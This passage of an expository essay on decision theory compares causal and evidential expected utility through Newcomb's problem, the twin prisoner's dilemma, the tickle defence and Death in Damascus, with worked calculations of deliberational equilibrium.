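# How much causal decision theory should assume when agents predict one another

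## The core rule and the cases that test it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent has a set of available acts, a value for each possible outcome, and a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1) in each way the world might be. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The standard rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

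Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in that average. Causal decision theory, developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, uses the agent's present credences in the facts that its act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory, which is older and simpler, uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent does the act. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes the difference as one between improving the world and giving oneself good news about it.

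For most everyday choices, it makes no difference whether an agent judges an act by what it causes or by what it indicates, because an act is usually a sign of a good outcome only when it helps to bring that outcome about. The difference matters when another agent, called a predictor, has forecast the choice and acted on the forecast. Most of the hard cases for causal decision theory involve a predictor.

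### Two averages

The formulas need one technical notion. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the acts now available. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, the agent usually does not know which, and it has no power to change which. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1981 version of causal decision theory on this notion; others spell out causal dependence differently. With v(A & K) for the value of doing act A when K is true, the two kinds of expected utility are:

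U(A) = Σ P(K) × v(A & K)

V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × v(A & K)

Each sum runs over all the dependency hypotheses. U is causal expected utility and V is evidential expected utility. The letters go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 used V for an act's worth as news and U for its efficacy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Both lines use the same values and differ only in that V counts the act as evidence about which K is true.

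### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and nothing it does now can change the contents.

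| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and that value is proportional to money. Given one-boxing, the probability of the million is 0.99; given two-boxing, it is 0.01. So:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

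V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and the margin is enormous. For U the agent needs a single number, p, its present credence that the million is in the box. That number stays put when the agent moves from evaluating one act to evaluating the other:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

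Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000 for every value of p, even though p will normally shift as the agent makes up its mind. An agent who is 90% confident that it will one-box should be 89.2% confident that the million is there, which gives an expected payoff of $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing. If its confidence that it will one-box drops to 10%, the figures fall to $108,000 and $109,000.

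The two averages can disagree even when the predictor is far less than 99% reliable. Let q be its reliability. Then V(one box) is q × $1,000,000, and V(two boxes) is (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher V when q is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He also lets the predictor be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, in which case q is the average of its two success rates as the agent estimates them. A predictor that said "one box" about everybody would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average would be exactly one half, and its forecasts would give no reason to one-box on either theory.

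### Dominance

The argument for two-boxing does not need the U formula. One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state of the world. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whether or not the million is there, so it dominates one-boxing, and the agent can ignore the probabilities.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, though. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying changes their chances. Everybody agrees that dominance applies only when the states are independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the dispute is over the kind of independence. An evidential decision theorist requires *probabilistic* independence, which means that the probability of each state is the same whichever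 act is chosen. A causal decision theorist requires only that the acts have no *influence* on the states. The contents of Newcomb's opaque box meet the causal requirement but not the evidential one.

Nozick argued for the causal reading with a case about inheritance, in a commentary published in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* piece *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene responsible also produces a bent for scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player. But choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick thought anyone would find this reasoning wild, because the son's choice of career cannot change who his father was. Dominance still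 seems the right way to reason here, even though the states are probabilistically dependent on the acts.

The example has a weakness, since the son's preference for scholarship already looks like evidence of the gene before he chooses anything. Nozick also warned against relying too much on such parallels. Whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the parallel should explain why the hard case is hard.

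In a more direct argument from the textbook chapter, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or contains the million. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and one-boxing means going against that advice.

Dominance reasoning also shows why U must be calculated over dependency hypotheses and not over just any list of states. Suppose the agent sorts the possibilities into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with fixed credences of 0.99 and 0.01. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse than one-boxing if the predictor is right and better if the predictor is wrong. With these states, the U formula gives the evidential figures of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. These states are the wrong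 ones to use because U requires states that the act cannot influence, and once the forecast has been made, the agent's act helps to determine whether it is *correct*.

None of this has produced agreement. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with attempts to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both; the rest proposed some form of cheating or thought the set-up impossible or contradictory. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one. Many of the magazine's readers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that a two-boxer fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still believes that taking both boxes is best. The standing complaint against causal decision theory is that two-boxers end up poorer, but this does not show that the theory's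 defenders have miscalculated.

### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem arises whenever two similar people face a prisoner's dilemma, so it can't be dismissed as science fiction about a being who scans brains and fills boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are.

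He rebuilt the dilemma with Newcomb's payoffs. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each can take $1,000 or leave it. If a prisoner leaves it, the other prisoner receives $1 million. Each prisoner therefore receives the million if and only if the other leaves the thousand, and can do nothing now to affect whether that happens.

Newcomb's problem differs only in that last condition, where the million depends on a forecast. Lewis removed this difference by arguing that a forecast need not come before the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to form a belief about what the agent will do, since an automatic process whose result *could* support a prediction is enough. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament and watch what it does. The other prisoner, as another person in the same situation, is the most readily available replica.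 The replica can be a poor one, because the predictive process need only be more than 50.05% reliable.

The pure case is a single round between psychological twins, who think alike and know it. If one twin leaves the thousand, the other almost certainly does too, so V is higher for leaving it. But neither twin's choice affects the other's, so U is higher for taking it, by exactly $1,000. The case is limited to one round because in a repeated game, leaving the thousand could cause the other player to leave it later, and U would include that effect. Lewis thought each prisoner should take the thousand, no matter how alike the two are or how certain they are of choosing alike.

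Lewis added that prisoner's dilemmas are deplorably common, so Newcomb's problem is common too. How common it is depends on the payoffs. In the textbook chapter's more traditional version, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. With an 80% chance that the partner chooses alike, the evidential average is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, so V is higher for silence. U is higher for confessing, which saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if the partner does not. But in this version silence has the higher V only if the chance of matching choices is above two thirds, and plenty of real partners would not reach that. Lewis's threshold is only 50.05% because he made one prize a thousand times the size of the other.

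### Assumptions and binding

We can use Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma to decide between U and V, but they are much less useful for deciding what a causal decision theorist should believe beyond the core rule, because the same act has the higher U whatever the agent's credences. In other cases, the ranking depends on what the agent expects to do, so that leaning towards one act gives evidence that another is better. This is called decision instability, and it is where causal decision theorists begin to disagree about how much their theory should contain.

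Their disagreement is often described in terms of "commitment", but the word has two unrelated meanings. A theory's commitments are the claims it accepts, such as that causation is real or that rational agents know their own minds. When a decision theory accepts a claim beyond its core rule, "assumption" is the clearer word. An agent makes a commitment when it settles a later choice in advance, and "binding" is the clearer word for that.

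An agent can benefit from binding itself without changing its decision theory. Suppose that the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, and that the agent can do something today that guarantees it will one-box. Binding now *causes* the favourable forecast. With a 99% reliable predictor, the U of binding is $990,000, against $11,000 for going in unbound and two-boxing. These are the same as the earlier V figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about character: a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Some of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* partly saw this. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor had yet to make its forecast. Several hoped to change their minds at the last minute, but an intention that the agent plans to drop does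 not bind it. Nozick remarked that these readers gave the predictor too little credit.

A theory can also be sparing in one respect and lavish in another. Evidential decision theory does without causation, which many philosophers find obscure. But V uses the probability of K *given the act*, and on the usual definition that means dividing by the agent's credence that it will do the act. Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have such credences while it is still deliberating. The U formula contains no term for the probability of the act, so a causal decision theorist can stay neutral on Levi's claim, at the price of relying on causation. It makes little sense, then, to ask whether a theory assumes a lot or a little overall. The additions have to be taken one at a time:

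- a notion of causation rich enough to say which facts an act can and cannot influence;
- a requirement on the agent's beliefs about its own choice, for instance that they settle down before it acts;
- further rules of choice that rule out some acts with the highest U, or break ties among them;
- assumptions about the other agent, such as how it makes its forecasts and what it wants;
- a way for choices made at one time to bind the agent at another;
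- a change in what the agent evaluates, from single acts to policies, meaning rules that fix what to do in every situation it might meet.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Brad Armendt defends a minimal version of the theory, which he calls unadorned. It only requires the agent to apply the U formula to its current beliefs. Armendt finds instability fascinating but denies that it is a problem for the theory. Joyce requires more of the agent in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. He argues that it should not settle on an act until it has taken in all the available information about what its acts would cause, and that the supposed counterexamples come from making it choose too soon.

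One reason to assume little is scope, since a theory that assumes perfect self-knowledge gives no guidance to an agent without it. Lewis used this argument against Ellery Eells, who had tried to derive two-boxing from evidential decision theory. Eells proposed that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence its choice could give about the forecast, so the act adds none and V agrees with U. That may be true of agents with that much insight, but people who lack it also have to choose, and a theory of rational choice should cover them. Another reason is that each extra premise adds a way for the theory to be wrong.

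Those who want to assume more can point to cases in which the core rule gives no steady answer, or gives one that leaves the agent worse off than some other way of choosing would have. They can also point out that causal decision theory itself began as an addition to a simpler theory. Lewis granted in 1981 that the noncausal theory was simpler, but argued for adding causal distinctions because the theory sometimes gave the wrong answer without them. A causal decision theorist can therefore hardly reject a further addition on grounds of simplicity alone.

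## What the theory must assume about causation

To apply the U formula, an agent has to know which facts its act can influence and which it can't. The notion of a dependency hypothesis takes that distinction for granted, and the founders of causal decision theory explained it in different ways. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow ranks their versions by how much each treats as settled about what would happen if the agent acted differently. All of them recommend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the choice between them depends on what each assumes.

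### Conditionals

In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis with a suggestion: an agent should replace the conditional probabilities in V with the probabilities of conditionals. The agent would stop asking how likely the million is *given that* it takes one box. It would ask how likely it is that *if* it took one box, it *would* get the million. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea and made it public, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If A □→ O stands for "if the agent did A, outcome O would result", the formula is:

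U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × v(O)

The sum is over the possible outcomes. On Stalnaker's account, the conditional is true if O happens in the nearest possible world in which the agent does A. The act has no effect on the forecast, so in the nearest world where the agent takes one box, that box holds whatever it actually holds. "If the agent took one box, it would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the million is there. Its probability is p, the agent's credence that the million is there, so the calculation is the same as before and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

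This depends on a particular reading of the conditional. Suppose a woman facing a perfect predictor has just taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Someone might say that if she had taken only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich. Someone else might say that the box would still have been empty and she would have nothing. Gallow notes that many people can hear both remarks as true. Only the second reading supports two-boxing, because it holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences. Stalnaker's formula has no symbol for causation, but we need a causal assumption to choose which reading to use.

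The formula also requires a fact about what would result from each act. Suppose that a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If nobody takes the bet, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then "the bettor would lose $99" and "the bettor would lose $100" are both false, so each gets a probability of zero. The U of taking the bet is therefore zero, the same as refusing it, even though the bet is certain to lose money.

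### Chances and factors

Lewis denied that such facts always exist, but he thought there were facts about what the *chances* would be. In his version, a dependency hypothesis lists the chances that would hold if the agent did each available act. The formula from the first section, U(A) = Σ P(K) × v(A & K), stays the same. For the coin, every hypothesis gives heads a chance of one half, so taking the bet has a U of −$99.50. Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses, one for each possible state of the opaque box, and two-boxing is $1,000 better on both.

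Lewis had misgivings about this account of the hypotheses and proposed it much more tentatively than the formula. Joyce later gave a reason to worry about it. Suppose that someone had had one more child than she ever actually will. Nothing in the actual world seems to determine the chance that this child would have become a dentist.

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid relying on conditionals, whose ordinary meaning he found ambiguous. He divided the world into factors that the agent cannot influence, K, and factors that it may influence, F:

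U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(F given K & A) × v(F & K & A)]

The outer sum runs over the K's and the inner sum over the F's. Inside the brackets, Skyrms used the same kind of conditional probability as V. A student's decision to study can therefore count as evidence that she will pass, because she can influence that, but not as evidence about how hard the examiners have already made the exam. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the box are part of K, so the agent weights them by p whichever act it evaluates, and two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000.

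Skyrms's version of causal decision theory assumes that what the agent can influence can be separated from what it cannot, and that the act and the factors outside the agent's influence together fix the chances of the outcomes. Gallow shows that this version agrees with Lewis's under fairly mild conditions, even if one holds more facts fixed than the other. Lewis started from conditionals and used them to explain causal dependence, while Skyrms started from influence and chance and used them to explain the conditionals.

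### Imaging

Joyce, following Howard Sobel, assumed less than Lewis about how settled the chances are. His version uses an operation called imaging, which revises a set of credences to fit the supposition that the agent does A. For each possible world W, the agent considers what would or might happen if it did A there, and moves its credence in W to the worlds that would result. Write W_A(X) for the probability, at W, that X would be true if the agent did A. Then:

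P_A(X) = Σ P(W) × W_A(X)

U(A) = Σ P_A(W) × v(W)

V uses conditioning rather than imaging. To condition on A, the agent throws out every world in which it does not do A and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. The agent in the table is undecided between taking one box and two, and faces a predictor that is 99% reliable.

| World | Credence now | Imaged on one-boxing | Conditioned on one-boxing |
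| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One box, box empty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Under imaging, the 0.495 in the last row moves up to "one box, box empty", because taking one box would not have filled it. One-boxing then has a U of $500,000, and the same operation gives two-boxing a U of $501,000. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with an everyday example. Learning that one owns a Rolex is evidence of being rich, but bringing it about that one owns a Rolex makes one poorer.

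When the chances are determinate, imaging can reproduce Lewis's results. When they are not, as with the possible dentist, Joyce requires only that the imaged credence fall within limits set by whatever the agent does expect about the chances. This flexibility means that the mathematics does not determine where the credence should go, so the agent needs causal opinions before it can image.

### Interventions in a graph

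A further version represents those opinions as a graph, with variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. Judea Pearl's expression do(A) means that something sets the choice to A from outside, and the formula becomes:

U(A) = Σ P(O given do(A)) × v(O)

In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's character to the forecast and to the agent's choice, from the forecast to the contents of the box, and from both the contents and the choice to the payoff. An intervention on the choice deletes the arrow from character to choice, so the choice no longer carries information about the character or the forecast. The probability of the million is therefore the same, p, given do(one box) or do(both boxes), and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

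The graph-based version of causal decision theory needs a correct causal graph, or at least credences over several candidates. It also has the agent treat its choice as if nothing had caused it, although the agent knows that the predictor relied on those causes. The usual defence is that deleting the causes from the graph is only a device for isolating what the choice affects. But the theorist still has to say where in the graph to intervene. Functional decision theorists hold that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted, so they intervene further upstream and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

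### Whether "causal" is the right word

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argued that a theory based on counterfactuals is distinct from causal decision theory proper, is better than it, and should have its own name. Suppose a man wants a window broken and sees that someone else's rock is about to break it. If he throws a rock too, his will knock the other one aside and break the window. His throw would *cause* what he wants, but the window will break even if he doesn't throw, so throwing would be wasted effort. Hedden grants that every existing version of causal decision theory tells the man not to throw, but he objects that this abandons the theory's guiding idea, that acts are good insofar as they are likely to cause good results.

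Gallow replies that "cause" covers two relations. One holds between particular events, such as the man's throw and the window's breaking, and it matters when we assign blame. The other is influence, which is absent in this case because the window would have broken even if the man hadn't thrown. Causal decision theory uses only influence, and its founders described it that way, apart from occasional lapses.

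Hedden also asks about acts that someone values for their own sake. A woman would like a walk before dinner, and dinner will end with cake or jello whatever she does. The theory counts the value of her walk, even though the walk does not cause itself, because v(A & K) is the value of the act together with the hypothesis. Suppose that a walk followed by cake is worth 4, either one alone is worth 2, and neither is worth 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, the U of walking is 3 and the U of staying in is 1.

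His remaining objection assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the early state of the universe together determine what everyone does. If an agent had acted differently, it seems that either the laws or the early state would have had to be different too, even though the agent's act causes neither. Lewis imagined a small, local violation of the actual laws just before the act. Others imagine microscopic differences in the early universe. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, proposes a reading of "if the agent had acted differently" on which neither would have been different. All these views give the same answer for almost every decision, and differ only on specially designed bets.

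Most of this dispute is about the name. Hedden's preferred formula is Stalnaker's, and Gallow thinks the founders chose "causal" to include people who analyzed influence without counterfactuals. One real difference remains, since Hedden doubts that the chances are determinate when the outcomes are not, and so would side with Joyce over Lewis. Gallow's distinction also means that the theory assumes less about causation than its name suggests. A causal decision theorist doesn't need to say when one particular event causes another, a question on which philosophers have never agreed.

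### Doing without causation

Evidential decision theory does not even need a notion of influence. Some of its supporters have been positivists, who distrusted causation because nobody could define it in terms of observable events. But the argument from parsimony does not depend on positivism, because a decision theory that works without causation makes one fewer assumption even if causation is a legitimate concept.

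With V, the agent also doesn't need to find the right states. The U formula went wrong when the agent sorted the possibilities by whether the predictor is right, but V is the same however the agent sorts them. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, counts this as a merit of the evidential approach.

A simpler theory is better only if it gives the right answers. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always contain the same amount. Each holds $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take Lefty, and $10 if it expected Righty. If the agent is certain that the prediction is accurate, the V of taking Lefty is $100 and the V of taking Righty is $10, so an evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see into both boxes would think this a waste of money, because Righty holds the same amount and is free.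 U is equal for the two boxes. An evidential decision theorist can answer that people who pay $50 for Lefty go home with $50, while people who take Righty for free go home with $10. Anyone who finds one-boxing sensible will probably find paying for Lefty sensible too.

Other evidential decision theorists agree that two-boxing is correct and have tried to justify it without using causation in the decision rule. Their main argument is called the tickle defence.

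### The tickle defence

Suppose that an agent feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once it has checked for the tickle, its choice tells it nothing more about the contents, so V agrees with U. Ordinary choosers have no such tickle. Eells argued that a rational chooser always has a substitute, called a metatickle, which is knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem the argument goes as follows:

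1. The predictor succeeds because some feature of the agent, C, influences both the forecast and the choice.
2. In a rational agent, C can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of them. Given T, the presence or absence of C makes no further difference to the act: P(A given T & C) = P(A given T & not-C).
3. The agent knows T, so its credence in T is 1 and T can drop out: P(A given C) = P(A given not-C).
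4. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical. So P(C given A) = P(C given not-A), and the act is no longer evidence about C.
5. The act was evidence about the forecast only because it was evidence about C. The probability of the million is therefore the same given either act.

V then gives two-boxing the same $1,000 advantage as U does. The agent still uses the V formula, but with more evidence. Eells still relied on causal assumptions, though. He assumed that the agent *believes* a causal hypothesis about how C works, and he had to assume that C does not act by changing the agent's decision rule. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, gave a version that does not mention common causes. He held that an agent acts on the credences it has at the end of deliberation, and that these already reflect any evidence the act could have provided.

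Lewis objected that agents without this self-knowledge also have to choose. Step 2 of the argument fails if something other than such an agent's beliefs and desires influences its choice. Step 3 fails if the agent cannot tell, before it acts, exactly how strong its beliefs and desires are.

With the standard prizes, V is higher for one-boxing whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. A 99% reliable predictor creates a gap of 0.98. Self-knowledge that removed 99% of this gap would leave 0.0098, nearly ten times the threshold, so V would still be higher for one-boxing.

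Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, lists Paul Horwich and Lewis among the critics who found gaps, hidden assumptions and idealizations in the tickle defence. Horwich also favors one-boxing. An evidential decision theorist who agrees with him about that would not welcome the defence even if it succeeded, because evidential decision theory would then no longer recommend one-boxing.

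Huttegger replies to Lewis that every decision theory is hard to apply. Assigning credences to dependency hypotheses means identifying and weighing all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be too hard for an imperfect agent. If the aim is to compare the best version of each theory, it doesn't matter that some agents cannot carry one of them out. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but it weakens the appeal to parsimony, because the evidential decision theorist has replaced an assumption about the world with a demanding one about self-knowledge.

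### Self-knowledge through deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey did not explain in detail how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. Skyrms tried to model the process and found that it could go wrong. In his model, the agent's confidence that it will take both boxes rises when V is higher for two-boxing and falls when V is higher for one-boxing. The gap between the two conditional probabilities is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

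An undecided agent therefore leans toward one box. As it nears certainty that it will take one box, the gap drops below 0.001, V becomes higher for two-boxing, and the agent becomes less confident again. It gets stuck just short of certainty, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", in Skyrms's words. As a rough illustration, if x is the agent's confidence that it will take both boxes and the gap is 3.92 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.98 when x is one half, the agent gets stuck when x is about 0.00026. It ends up two-boxing only if it was more than 99.97% sure of doing so at the start.

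Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which would push the agent out of its indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of an agent's beliefs or preferences about the outcomes, so adding it would create a new decision theory. He instead drops Skyrms's assumption that the agent finishes learning about itself just when it becomes certain what it will do. An agent could know its own mind perfectly and still be undecided, or lean heavily toward one act with a lot left to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities approach each other as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent is currently inclined to do, and stay equal once they meet.

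Suppose the probability that the opaque box contains the million starts at 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. The agent first leans toward one-boxing, because V is far higher for that act. Meanwhile, the gap between the two probabilities keeps closing, and once it falls below 0.001 the agent starts to lean toward two-boxing. From almost any starting point, it ends up certain that it will take both boxes. Skyrms's agent stopped when V was equal for the two acts, as if it had nothing left to learn. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop there while its acts are still evidence about what the box contains.

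The result holds only if deliberation closes the gap, or comes close enough, and Huttegger grants that it may not. An agent might deliberate in circles and learn nothing. It might also believe that the predictor knows more than it does about how it makes decisions. It then cannot obtain some of the evidence, however long it deliberates, and may take one box. Huttegger says that such an agent does not see itself as acting with *integrity*, meaning purely on its credences, its values and a decision rule it endorses. He adds that a causal decision theorist in the same position may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

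This exception is large, because it is natural to imagine Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has inside knowledge of the agent. Suppose an agent has reflected as much as it can and still thinks the predictor has a 51% chance of having foreseen its act, whichever act it chooses. V is then higher for one-boxing. An evidential decision theorist who wants to recommend two-boxing without appealing to causation therefore has to assume that the agent knows nearly everything the predictor knows about the agent's decision-making, while a causal decision theorist can recommend it to agents with any degree of self-knowledge. Parsimony is a better argument for those who accept one-boxing, since they need to assume neither causation nor the extra self-knowledge.

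Khan extended Huttegger's model to an unstable problem based on a story that Gibbard and Harper used. In it, Death will come for Tereza tomorrow in either Damascus, where she is now, or Aleppo, and he is very good at predicting where she will be. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1 from her payoff.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
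| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Neither act dominates. Staying has the higher V, since Death will probably find Tereza either way and staying saves the fare. If she follows causal decision theory, leaning toward either act makes the other look better. On Joyce's version, she would settle at a probability of fleeing a little under one half.

In Huttegger's model, Tereza need not get there. Given the payoffs, V is higher for staying whenever the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and the probability that he is there given that she flees add up to more than 0.9. The ranking therefore depends on the sum of the two probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on the difference between two conditional probabilities, and closing that difference always led to two-boxing. Khan thinks it plausible that the two probabilities would move toward each other by equal amounts,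 which would leave the sum unchanged. Tereza's starting beliefs would then determine where she ends up. If Death is 99% reliable in both cities, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and she becomes certain that she will stay.

The agent could reach Joyce's answer if she started in exactly the right place. Otherwise, the two probabilities would have to change by different amounts, and at just the right rate relative to her changing inclinations. Khan concludes that the agreement would look forced.

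### Deterministic laws

Causal decision theorists face a related difficulty when an agent's act is evidence about the laws of nature or the distant past. Arif Ahmed devised bets that exploit this, and *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) uses two variants of them. Let D be a set of deterministic laws that an agent thinks is more likely true than false. In the first bet, the agent raises its hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and it cares only about being right, so it should obviously raise its hand. In the second bet, H is the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The agent very much wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep its hand down. It cannot influence the past, so this is Newcomb's problem again, and a causal decision theorist should keep the hand down. Elga proved that no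 theory can give both answers from the same credences if it values each act by supposing that the agent does it and averaging over the results. If D and H are both true, the agent raises its hand, so nobody can coherently hold both fixed while supposing that the hand stays down. Fusco answers that the credences need not be the same in the two bets. She treats the true laws as a predictor, with D as the agent's best guess about which predictor it faces. As the agent deliberates, the prizes change how likely it thinks it is to do each act, and its credences about what the predictor foresaw change too. The two bets have different prizes, so the agent may have different credences by the time it chooses, and Elga's proof would not apply. Her reply requires an agent that revises its beliefs while it deliberates, and an exception to the usual view that an agent's desires should not affect its beliefs.

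## Whether the agent must reach stable beliefs about its own choice

Fusco's reply to Elga relies on an agent whose credences about its own act change as it deliberates. When a decision is unstable, those credences can keep changing, and each change can reverse the ranking of the acts. A causal decision theorist then has to say whether the agent may act on whatever it believes when it stops deliberating, or must first reach stable beliefs.

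### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper published the standard example in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. When Death knocks on his door there the next day, the man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he had looked surprised because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

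In Gibbard and Harper's version, which Armendt quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from very reliable forecasts, that lists a city for each person. He also knows that people die only if they are in the city listed for them.

Suppose surviving is worth 100 to the man, dying is worth 0, and the ride reduces his payoff by 10. These are Khan's payoffs multiplied by ten.

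| | Appointment in Damascus | Appointment in Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Ride to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

Suppose also that Death forecasts either choice with 90% reliability. Let x be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the appointment is in Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x, which gives:

U(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 10 = 80 − 80x

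U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

| x | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 26 |
| 0.4375 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 82 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 |

The two acts have equal causal expected utility only when x is 0.4375. He has a 10% chance of surviving given either act, so V(Damascus) is 10 and V(Aleppo) is 0, whatever x is.

### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms modeled how such a person's beliefs change, and Pacuit (2012) sets out the model step by step in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*. The man starts in a state of indecision, which is a list of the probabilities he gives to his acts. The value of that state, called the status quo, is the average of the acts' U's weighted by those probabilities. He becomes more confident that he will do an act whose U is above the status quo. This changes his credence about the appointment, so he recalculates U.

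Skyrms did not insist on one formula for the change in confidence, only that the rule should "seek the good". Such a rule raises an act's probability only if its U is above the status quo, and it raises the combined probability of all the acts that are above it. The Nash rule is an example. Write c(A) for the amount by which U(A) exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. Then:

x′ = (k × x + c(Aleppo)) / (k + c(Aleppo) + c(Damascus))

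The number k is an index of caution, and a higher k means smaller steps. Suppose that x starts at 0.2 and k is 100. The U of riding is 64 and the U of staying is 26, so:

status quo = 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 26 = 33.6

c(Aleppo) = 64 − 33.6 = 30.4, and c(Damascus) = 0

x′ = (100 × 0.2 + 30.4) / (100 + 30.4) = 50.4 / 130.4 ≈ 0.387

Two more steps take him to about 0.416 and 0.427, and he keeps approaching 0.4375. A less cautious man with k at 10 would jump from 0.2 to 0.80, fall back to 0.14, and keep oscillating. Armendt notes that an agent whose steps shrink over time can avoid this.

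At 0.4375 neither act has a higher expected utility than the status quo, so the man has no reason to change his mind and is in a deliberational equilibrium. All rules that seek the good have the same equilibria, so this does not depend on which one he uses. At least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in his beliefs lead to small changes in the updated beliefs. This follows from Brouwer's theorem, which implies that any continuous map from the space of his possible beliefs to itself leaves some point unchanged.

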